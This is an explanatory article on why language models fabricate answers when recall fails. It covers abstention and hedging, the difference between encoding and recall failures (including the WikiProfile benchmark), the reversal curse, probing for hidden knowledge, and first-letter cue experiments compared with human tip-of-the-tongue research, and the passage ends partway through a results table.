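# How language models behave when they fail to recall information

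## How a model answers from memory, and what it can do when the answer does not come

A large language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. People often ask it factual questions when it has no document or search engine to consult, so it can answer only from what it learned in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

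Researchers call a question that a model must answer from memory a closed-book question. DeepSeek-V3 failed this one, but its three wrong dates don't show whether it never stored the correct date (an encoding failure) or stored it and could not retrieve it (a recall failure).

### From question to answer

A model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion. A fact such as a person's birthday exists in the model, if at all, as a tendency of the whole network to continue certain texts in a certain way, rather than as an entry in a table.

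Text enters and leaves the network as tokens, chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The capitalised name DEEPSEEK, for instance, splits into D, EEP, SEE and K. For the tokens so far, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the calculation repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, which a higher temperature, T, makes more even. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20% at T = 1, they have about 66, 24 and 11% at T = 0.5, and about 42, 32 and 26% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy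 decoding. Greedy decoding should return the same date every time, so the three different birthdays suggest that the model's answers were sampled and that no single date was much more probable than the others.

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that this text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Pretraining produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence as fine-tuning on examples so that the model follows instructions, then optimisation on human feedback and, more recently, on tasks where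 a program can verify the answer.

That last step has produced reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before the final answer. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, and each one becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can work with intermediate results. Kalai and colleagues show the difference with the task of counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which is awkward for a model that processes text as tokens. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter in its trace and correctly answered 1.

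### Why there is no "not found"

A language model has no equivalent of the empty result a database returns when an entry is missing. The formula above gives every token some probability, so there is always a next token to pick. If the text so far is "Adam Kalai was born on", a date usually comes next, so the model will assign most of its probability to dates whether or not it has the right one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an idealised autocomplete system trained on error-free text. The system would spell correctly because spelling follows recurring patterns, but it could still make up a birthday missing from its training text, because the other birthdays don't help predict it. A birthday guessed with no information is right about once in 365 tries.

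"I don't know" is a string of tokens, just as a date is. When asked for a date, a model will produce "I don't know" only if training has made those tokens probable enough in that situation compared with the possible dates.

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever its architecture. They don't attribute them to writing one word at a time, since people also speak one word at a time. They also don't think fabrication is inevitable. A program that used a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never make anything up, though it would be of little use. A model can therefore abstain, but post-training has to teach it when to do so, and the common practice of grading models on accuracy alone encourages guessing instead.

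### What a model may do instead

Take an invented case. The public library of a small town opened in 1911, a user asks a model for the year, and the year does not come. The reply could take any of these forms:

| Response | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | "The library opened in 1924." |
| Hedged answer | "I think it was 1924, but I'm not certain." |
| Vaguer but true answer | "It opened early in the twentieth century." |
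| Abstention | "I don't know when it opened." |
| Repetition | "The library opened in the year that the library opened in the year that the library opened in…" |
| Renewed search in a reasoning trace | "The railway came in 1906 and the library a few years later. 1909? No, the mayor who opened it took office in 1910. So 1911." |
| Looking it up with a tool | "The town's website, which I have just searched, gives 1911." |

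Fabrication here means giving a specific, fluent and false answer when recall fails. The more common term, "hallucination", also covers other errors, such as contradicting a document the user supplied. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses a third term, "confabulation", for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that tend to vary between samples, as the birthdays did. A reply can mix recalled and fabricated parts. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three got the title and year wrong, but ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon. DeepSeek's chatbot named Harvard, and Meta's Llama named MIT.

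The line between hedging and abstention is less settled than the table suggests, because studies draw it in different places. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, treats abstention as a spectrum and counts a reply that declines and then guesses as partial abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues also count a response as abstention if it communicates uncertainty or caveats. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, label the two separately but add them together in their main measure of restraint. Abstention rates are therefore hard to compare across studies. In what follows, abstention means that the model gives no answer, and hedging means that it gives an answer with words or a number expressing doubt.

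Models differ a great deal in how often they abstain or hedge and how often they give a false answer. Şenol and colleagues put the same 3,000 questions to 14 models, with search and reasoning switched off. GPT-4o mini abstained or hedged on 27.5% of them and gave an unqualified false answer on about 65%. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the figures were 86% and 11%. A comparison with human coders showed that the automatic labels somewhat exaggerate the differences between models, but the exaggeration is hardly large enough to explain this gap.

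People who don't know a specific answer often give a vaguer one that is still true. Someone who does not know that the cyclist Allan Peiper comes from the Australian state of Victoria can still say that he is Australian. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) name this behaviour after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say as much as the conversation requires and assert only what they have grounds for. They tested whether Pythia models, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, retreat in this way when a sentence concerns an invented person or company. When two of the models completed such sentences, the completions were overwhelmingly specific under both greedy decoding and sampling. A separate test across model sizes compared the probability of specific completions with that of true generic ones. Small models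 gave higher probability to the generic wording, but larger models gave it to the specific wording, even where that was wrong. Pythia models have had no post-training, so the result describes what pretraining alone produces, and an assistant could have learned to retreat later.

Repetition occurs mostly in weaker or less trained models. It happens because a phrase becomes more probable once it has occurred, and each recurrence raises its probability further. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) groups repetition with other "fallback behaviors" of models under uncertainty.

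Unlike the other options in the table, the last two may still produce the right year. A reasoning trace gives the model more chances to produce words that lead to the fact, though it can also lead to a wrong year with a plausible explanation. A search tool bypasses the model's memory, so researchers turn it off when they want to measure recall. But Kalai and colleagues observe that if the search finds nothing, the model must again choose between guessing and abstaining.

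### What looks like failed recall but is not

A wrong or missing answer shows a failure of recall only if there was a fact to recall. Some questions have no answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. Others are about something that does not exist. The benchmark evaluation *Jev in Medicine* (2026), for example, includes 100 multiple-choice questions about a fictional organ.

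*Jev in Medicine* reports that Jev, the system under evaluation, picked a substantive option for 52 of them, "None of the above" for 38 and "I don't know" for only 10. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did no better at this. It got 94.6% of answerable questions right but chose "I don't know" for just 8.6% of the questions where that was correct. Neither model had any warning that such questions might come up.

A birthday that no text records is an in-between case, because the person could tell you the date but no model could have learned it. Kalai and colleagues count such birthdays among the questions that will stay unanswerable however good models become. The right response for a model is the same as for the fictional organ or for a fact that it once stored and cannot reach, so test sets easily mix the three.

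When a question is ambiguous or incomplete, the useful reply is a clarifying question, because the model's memory is not at fault. A user who asks about phones may mean landlines and get an answer about mobile phones, and nothing in the question shows the mistake. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner states a dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but leaves out the dog's weight. Some questions are both ambiguous and hard to answer from memory. When asked what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion, one of them an investment fund, and none asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

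A model can also give a false answer because it learned a falsehood. If a guidebook misprinted the library's opening year as 1912 and a hundred websites copied it, a model that answers 1912 has recalled its training data correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to "garbage in, garbage out" and note that post-training removes some of them, especially common misconceptions. Repeated sampling can help distinguish learned falsehoods from fabrications, since a learned falsehood should recur across samples, while DeepSeek-V3's dates changed every time. The test is only rough, because a model may also repeat the same guess.

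Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models on four equal groups of questions, which covered fabricated entities, events after the model's training data ended, values that the researchers had blacked out of a document, and obscure but real facts. Only the last group tests recall in the sense used here, and the models gave a correct, unqualified answer to those questions 23.6% of the time. Scores on the blacked-out documents showed no detectable association with scores on the other three groups, which correlated strongly with one another (0.82 to 0.95). Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, ranked first on the documents and tenth on the fabricated entities. With so few models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that noticing a gap in a document and noticing a gap in memory are partly separate abilities.

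Researchers have also used probes to look for the difference inside models. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to read a property from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

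Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on six open-weight models to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. A probe trained on one set of maths problems with missing information also worked on another such set, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.97. A probe trained on questions that nobody can answer scored about 0.995 on questions of that kind, but between 0.46 and 0.57 on one of the maths sets. The gap may reflect two different internal signals, or the probe may have learned the style in which people write questions that nobody can answer, since a classifier given only the words reached 0.94 on them. When the researchers removed what the wording could predict, transfer to the maths problems improved in several models, but they leave the question of separate signals unresolved.

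## Facts a model never stored and facts it cannot reach

Wrong answers such as DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays don't by themselves show whether the model failed to encode a fact or failed to recall it. One way to separate the two is to train a model from scratch, so that researchers know exactly what is in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They pretrained small models on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the pretraining biographies.

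Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on a single biography per person memorised the text but got almost none of the test questions right, whatever the model size or length of training. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies that differed in wording or sentence order. Using probes, they traced the difference to where the models stored the details. After varied training, the activations at a person's name already contained nearly everything about that person. When the models had seen only one fixed text per person, the details also depended on the biography's other words, which are missing from a question that gives only the name.

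So a model can store a fact in its parameters and still be unable to answer a plain question about it. But the models in this experiment had under a billion parameters and were trained on little besides biographies. The experiment can't show how often the same thing happens in a commercial model, whose training text outsiders don't know.

### Testing for storage from the outside

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoid this problem with a test that needs only a model's answers. They take facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training text. To see whether a model has stored a fact, they show it the opening of the article, cut off just before the fact is complete. They test whether the model can reach the fact by asking a question without the passage.

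Each fact in the benchmark, WikiProfile, links two things, called the subject and the object, with the subject appearing first in the article. For instance, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money reports that three former members of the group Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. A direct question asks for the object (who was the bassist?), and a reverse question asks for the subject (which band did Paterson form with the three?). WikiProfile has ten tasks for each fact. Two test encoding. In one, the model continues the article from the point where Paterson's name should come, and in the other, it answers the direct question with the passage in front of it. Four tasks are closed-book and ask the direct and reverse questions, each once in wording close to the article's and once as a user might type it. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those questions.

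The model attempts each task eight times at a temperature of 1, and a second model grades the answers. The question grade is

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

and a task passes if g(q) is above 0.5. A model *encodes* a fact if at least one of the two encoding tasks passes. It *knows* the fact if all four closed-book questions pass. Answers that are right but too general, and replies that attempt no answer, drop out of the formula. A model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would therefore score 1, although such ungraded replies made up less than 5% of the total.

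Calderon and colleagues run the closed-book questions twice, with and without "thinking". The word covers the reasoning traces of models trained to write them and also those that a step-by-step prompt draws from other models. They never allow thinking on the encoding tasks, since a model might then work the answer out from other facts. This gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
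|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

For fewer than 0.5% of facts, a model knew the fact without thinking but failed both encoding tasks. The researchers attributed these cases to noise and excluded them.

Here is how the scoring might go for the bassist of Love and Money, with invented counts:

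| Task | Correct | Incorrect | Ungraded | g(q) | g(q) with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | not run |
| Question after the passage | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | not run |
| Direct | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Direct, everyday wording | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Reverse | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Reverse, everyday wording | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The model passes both encoding tasks, although passing one would have been enough. Without thinking, it fails both reverse questions, the last because it scores exactly 0.5 and passing requires more than that. With thinking, it passes all four, so the fact's profile is recall with thinking. If the score on the last question had stayed at 0.50 with thinking, the fact would have counted as a recall failure. An ordinary benchmark that asked only the direct question would have recorded a success.

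### What thirteen models had stored

The facts come from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, selected candidate facts, wrote the questions and checked them against a search engine. The researchers discarded a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous, leaving 2,150 facts. Thirteen models, each run with and without thinking, produced about 4.5 million answers. The table gives the results for seven of the models as percentages of facts. Inference without encoding accounts for the remainder, which is never more than about 1%.

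| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models when the study appeared, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% without thinking and 11 to 12% with thinking. By this measure, most of their remaining errors concern facts they have stored. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for a general audience, Calderon and Yona (2026) infer that future gains in factual accuracy may come less from larger models and more data than from better use of what models already store.

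Calderon and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 models in four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. As size increases, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rise from 13% to about a third and stay there. They conclude that scale increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve its access to those facts. Their figures also support a milder conclusion, because access does improve with size in this family. The share of encoded facts that a model recalls directly rises from about 6% in the smallest model to 24%, 37% and 47% in the larger ones. Recall failures still don't become rarer, because the larger models store many more facts that they can fail to recall.

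In models trained to write reasoning traces, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 20% of the facts it had not encoded. The facts need no chain of deduction, so Calderon and colleagues take this difference as a sign that thinking mostly helps a model reach what it has stored.

Some recovery would happen by chance, since a model that narrowly failed to recall a fact the first time might succeed on any second attempt. But chance should not make a model more consistent, and six of the models trained to reason also had more questions that they answered correctly on nearly every attempt. The larger Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer reliably, so a wider spread of guesses may explain much of their gain.

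### Rare facts

To see which stored facts are hard to reach, Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages with the fifth from the least visited. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The strong models had stored nearly all of the rare facts, whereas earlier work had usually attributed poor performance on rare facts to a lack of storage capacity. Thinking helped more with rare facts, adding 20 points compared with 11 for popular ones.

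The encoding and recall gaps between rare and popular facts are not quite comparable, because encoding scores near 100% leave little room for a gap. Rare facts were eleven times as likely as popular ones not to be encoded (5.5% against 0.5%) but, once encoded, only 2.4 times as likely not to be recalled. Rarity therefore seems to harm encoding as well as recall. Gemini 3 Pro still lost far more rare facts at recall than at encoding, because encoding failures were so few. In small models such as Gemma 3 4B, the encoding gap was large as well.

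### The reversal curse

Reverse questions are the other weak spot, and a known effect there makes it harder to tell a storage failure from an access failure. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one naming Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When the description came first in training, the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description 50% of the time but never the name, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The model can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the failure is not one of logic.

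Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child. It succeeded on 33%, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. The researchers suspect that few texts mention the parent first, though they could not inspect GPT-4's training data.

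WikiProfile shows a weaker version of the effect in newer models. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9% and both reverse questions on 74%, and 12 of the 13 models did better on the direct questions. In multiple choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model that can pick out the right answer must hold the association in both directions and fail only at producing the answer. They compare this to the feeling of knowing in people, who often expect to recognise an answer that they can't recall.

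An earlier experiment suggests a different explanation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the same kind of invented celebrities, then tested them with open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. After training on sentences that put the name before the description, Llama 3 8B scored 2.7 out of 100 when it had to supply the name, but chose the right name from the options 78% of the time. After training with the description first, it scored 86 when supplying the name, but chose correctly only 31% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

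A model that stored the association in both directions should still be able to use it when the options appear. A better explanation is that the model starts from the names in the options and recalls what follows each one, which works only if training put the name first. When Lin and colleagues told models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in at least 70% of cases and usually in more than 90%. In the Love and Money example, the options for the reverse question include the band's name. A model can recall Bobby Paterson from that name, so a correct choice doesn't show that it could recall the band from his.

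Training experiments also support this. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse by having the model fill in hidden words in a sentence. These methods worked only if the hidden words sometimes included the first-mentioned entity; otherwise, reversal accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they could run the comparison. Even in models that overcame the curse, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not find a common step leading from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues interpreted this as the model storing the two directions as separate entries, though a linear probe could have missed a more complicated link. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes the curse to word order rather than a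 misunderstanding of inverse relations, since training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal.

If the two directions of a fact are separate entries, a model that fails a reverse question may never have stored the reverse entry. WikiProfile cannot detect this, because the answer in both of its encoding tasks is the object, so they test only the forward direction. Calderon and colleagues found that the gap between direct and reverse questions persists when they include unencoded facts and when they compare answers of the same type, such as people with people. These checks make the gap credible but don't establish its cause. The cause matters for the headline figures, because in the larger models 40 to 50% of the facts not known without thinking failed on the reverse questions alone, and calling all of these failures of recall is partly a choice of definition. Thinking cut GPT-5's gap from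 9 points to 2, which suggests that the forward entry is often enough to answer a reverse question.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

The test counts a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the encoding tasks, but as known only if it passes all of the knowledge tasks, so it would find a gap even if models could reach everything they had stored. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any task, independently of the others and whether or not it sees the passage. It would encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66% (0.9⁴). GPT-5 encoded 95% and directly recalled 62%. This example exaggerates the problem, because a model that fails one question about a fact is likely to fail others too, but it shows that the size of the gap alone is weak evidence that models can't reach facts they have stored.

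Sampling adds to the effect for facts a model gets right only some of the time. If each answer has a 70% chance of being correct, a task with eight samples passes about 81% of the time. The model would then count as encoding the fact in 96% of runs and as knowing it in 42%. If each answer has a 90% chance, a task passes 99.5% of the time and sampling hardly matters.

Calderon and colleagues defend the design with several checks. When they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to as much as 0.99, frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors. This rules out an artefact of the 0.5 threshold, but every version still compared a "some" criterion with an "all" criterion, and a stricter pass mark should widen the gap between them. They also resampled the eight answers and found that the share of facts passing a given task is stable to within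 half a percentage point. Individual facts can still switch between passing and failing without changing that share, and the profiles depend on individual facts passing four tasks together. Finally, 104 comparisons between the two phrasings showed no significant differences in overall results, but the same facts may not pass under both.

They deal more fully with errors in the materials. A second grading model agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. For 237 facts, there was at least one question that all the strongest models had failed. The researchers read all ten questions for each of these facts and threw out 43. They also found 3 errors among 50 further facts where three of four models had failed. One faulty question out of four is enough to make a known fact count as a recall failure, so the remaining errors inflate the number of recall failures, but probably not by much.

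The direct questions alone give a fairer estimate, because they require the same information as the encoding tasks, in the same direction, but without the passage. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 35% under the full rule, which includes reverse questions. About half of its apparent recall problem therefore comes from the reverse questions. The 17% is probably still a little high, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers both questions correctly. Comparisons between popular and rare facts, or between thinking and no thinking, are safer because they apply the same rule to both sides.

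A model might also infer a fact that it never stored from the passage of about 100 words that it is given. For example, an article that has already named a politician's party and decade narrows down which election comes next. Calderon and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing only completions that they judged hard to guess, checking that the answer was not in the passage, and switching thinking off. Gemma 3 1B saw the same passages and failed to encode 85% of the facts, so a small model could not guess most of the answers from the passages. But a stronger model is better at guessing, even without a reasoning trace. Testing frontier models on facts that they could not have stored, such as those in invented variants of real articles, would show how often they complete a passage correctly by inference alone. Until then, 95 to 98% is best read as an upper estimate of what these models had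 stored, at least for facts that the passage helps them guess.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) supply no passage, and they avoid the mismatch between "some" and "all" by using "some" throughout. They reword a question up to 30 times, vary the instructions and sampling settings, and count the knowledge as accessible if any version brings a correct answer. They call a wrong answer a semantic illusion if some version corrects it, and a confabulation if no version does and the model never expresses uncertainty. They point out that adding versions can only move an error from confabulation to semantic illusion, so the share of confabulations is an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. The labels mostly stop changing after about ten rewordings.

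This test errs in the opposite direction from the rule of four passes. A model that guesses right once in 20 attempts on average would get at least one correct answer in 30 attempts 79% of the time. Kim and colleagues show that the rewordings leak almost no information about the answer, but this does not rule out lucky guesses. For the typical question they count as accessible, only 17% of rewordings got a correct answer from a Gemma model and 13% from a Llama model. Some of these questions will involve facts that the model holds weakly, and others were probably answered by lucky guesses. *HACK* (2025) sorts errors by the model's certainty as well as by whether it has the knowledge, because a model can be highly certain of a wrong answer.

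### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

A model might also hold a fact that it cannot produce in any number of attempts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such cases by defining knowledge as the ability to rank answers. They pair every correct answer to a question with every wrong one and compute

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

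The score can be external, using only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, or internal, in which case it may use activations. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks answers better than any external one.

One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The researchers paired each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones, and the correct answer had the higher probability in three of the eight pairs. When they asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, the correct answer scored higher in five pairs. A probe on the model's activations ranked all eight pairs correctly.

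They repeated this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The probe beat the best external score for every combination of model and topic, by a relative 40% on average. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. On 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate in 9% of all questions. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

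That would be an extreme recall failure. It would also limit how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy. Greedy decoding scored 21.2%, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32% if the correct answer had been added to the list whenever the model had not produced it.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, doubt that much of what probes find is hidden. They asked a model of 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises, and it answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUC of 0.89. The scores were shifted towards "yes", and correcting the shift with one number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter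 model, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

This explanation doesn't apply directly to the results of Gekhman and colleagues. They compared answers to the same question, so a shift common to all the answers cancels out, and they had already tested the probe against output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues also used artificial logic and maze problems, not recall tasks. A stronger objection comes from their finding that when models wrote out conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on correct answers that matched the reference wording exactly and on wrong answers sampled at a high temperature. The probe could have partly learned what a reference answer looks like, which would favour the correct answers they added by hand.

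Even if the 9% figure holds, ranking an answer first is weaker evidence of storage than reproducing it, because a model can pick out the right name among wrong ones without having stored the full fact. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that the question failed to bring out. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question and no surrounding text, so all 1,000 samples came from the same unhelpful prompt. Showing the models a source passage for the questions in the 9% would directly test Calderon and colleagues' suggestion.

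## Answers that a small cue brings out

Psychologists who study human memory often give people a much smaller hint than a source passage, such as the first letter of the word they are trying to recall. In 2026, two groups of researchers tried this with language models. If a model repeatedly fails but gives the full answer after one letter, the rest of the answer must have come from its parameters. It is less clear that the model had stored the fact, because the letter also makes guessing easier.

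### Memories that are available but not accessible

The idea goes back to *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966). Tulving and Pearlstone played recorded word lists to 929 high-school students. The name of a category came before the words that belonged to it, for example "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". In the test, half of the students got an answer sheet with the category names, and half got one without. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the names raised average recall from about 16 words to about 36. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the missing words were available, meaning still in memory, but not accessible without the cue.

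The researchers also checked whether the students had guessed from the category names. On the list with the smallest clear difference, students who saw the names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others, counting both right and wrong answers. Judging by norms for what people say when they hear a category name, about 5% of guesses would match a word on the list, so guessing could explain about 0.16 of the 1.7 extra correct words.

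A person who can't recall an acquaintance's name may recall it later or pick it out from a list (Koriat, 2000). In the tip-of-the-tongue state, the person also feels that the word is about to come. To induce this state, Brown and McNeill read 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism" (*The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, 1966). The students reported 360 such states. In the 233 cases where the researchers could identify the word a student was trying to recall, the student guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time. Students trying to recall "sampan", a kind of boat, came up with "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong". People have the experience about once a week and find the word during it about half the time, according to Brown's *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (1991). Being given the first letter helps them. In one experiment, people who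 had missed a general-knowledge question recalled the answer more often when given its first letter than when given a wrong letter or none.

Tip-of-the-tongue states in people are only partly comparable to recall failures in models. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define the state as a feeling, and a cueing experiment on a model does not test for feelings. The cause may differ too. Scientific American's *Explaining Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences* describes a study that traces the human state to weak connections between the sounds of a word, whereas a language model handles text as tokens. Researchers can still use the same method on models, which is to wait for a failure, supply a small part of the answer, and see whether the rest follows.

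### One letter after 21 failures

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, applied this method to six open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word each one defines. They left out proper nouns and definitions that gave away part of the word. One of the models reworded the definitions so that a model couldn't answer correctly just by completing a memorised dictionary entry.

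Xia and colleagues give a model 21 attempts at each word, one greedy answer and 20 samples at a temperature of 1. The word counts as a failure if no attempt contains an acceptable answer. In a separate test, the model chooses the word from four options, shown in four different orders. The model counts as recognising the word if it chooses correctly in at least three orders, and as not recognising it if it does so in one or none. The researchers then ask for each failed word again, adding the correct first letter (in Chinese, the first character), adding a wrong one, or repeating the question unchanged.

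In one episode, the definition described the belief that countries should run their foreign relations on their own, without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but it chose the right word, "unilateralism", when given four options, whatever order they were in. When the prompt added that the word begins with u, the model produced "unilateralism" in 20 of 20 samples. It never did so in 20 fresh samples without the letter, or with a wrong letter. When the researchers rejected its first answer and asked about the word they meant, it replied that it didn't know the word. Xia and colleagues note that few episodes are this clear-cut.

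A model that fails to give a word in one greedy attempt and 20 samples may still be able to produce it. If each sample has probability p of giving the word, all 20 miss with probability (1 − p)^20, which is 36% for p = 5%, 12% for p = 10% and 5% for p = 14%. At the 95% confidence level, 20 misses therefore rule out only success rates above about 14%. The greedy attempt adds little, since it shows only that the word was not the model's first choice. Some failed words will appear on a second try by chance, so a retry with the prompt unchanged is the right baseline for judging the cue.

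The models failed on 15 to 29% of the English words and 57 to 72% of the Chinese ones, which came from a harder set. They recognised most of the words they missed, with recognised words outnumbering unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. But a model can also choose correctly because only one option fits the definition. When Xia and colleagues replaced the answer with another word that roughly fitted, four of the models consistently picked this decoy in 28 to 41% of cases. When the real answer was an option, they picked it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had picked the decoy. Tulving and Pearlstone had a similar reservation about recognition tests, in which the person sees the whole item. The cue test avoids this problem because the model has to produce the word.

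The table gives the share of failed words that came out, pooled over the six models:

| Second attempt | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged retry | 11.2% | 4.5% |
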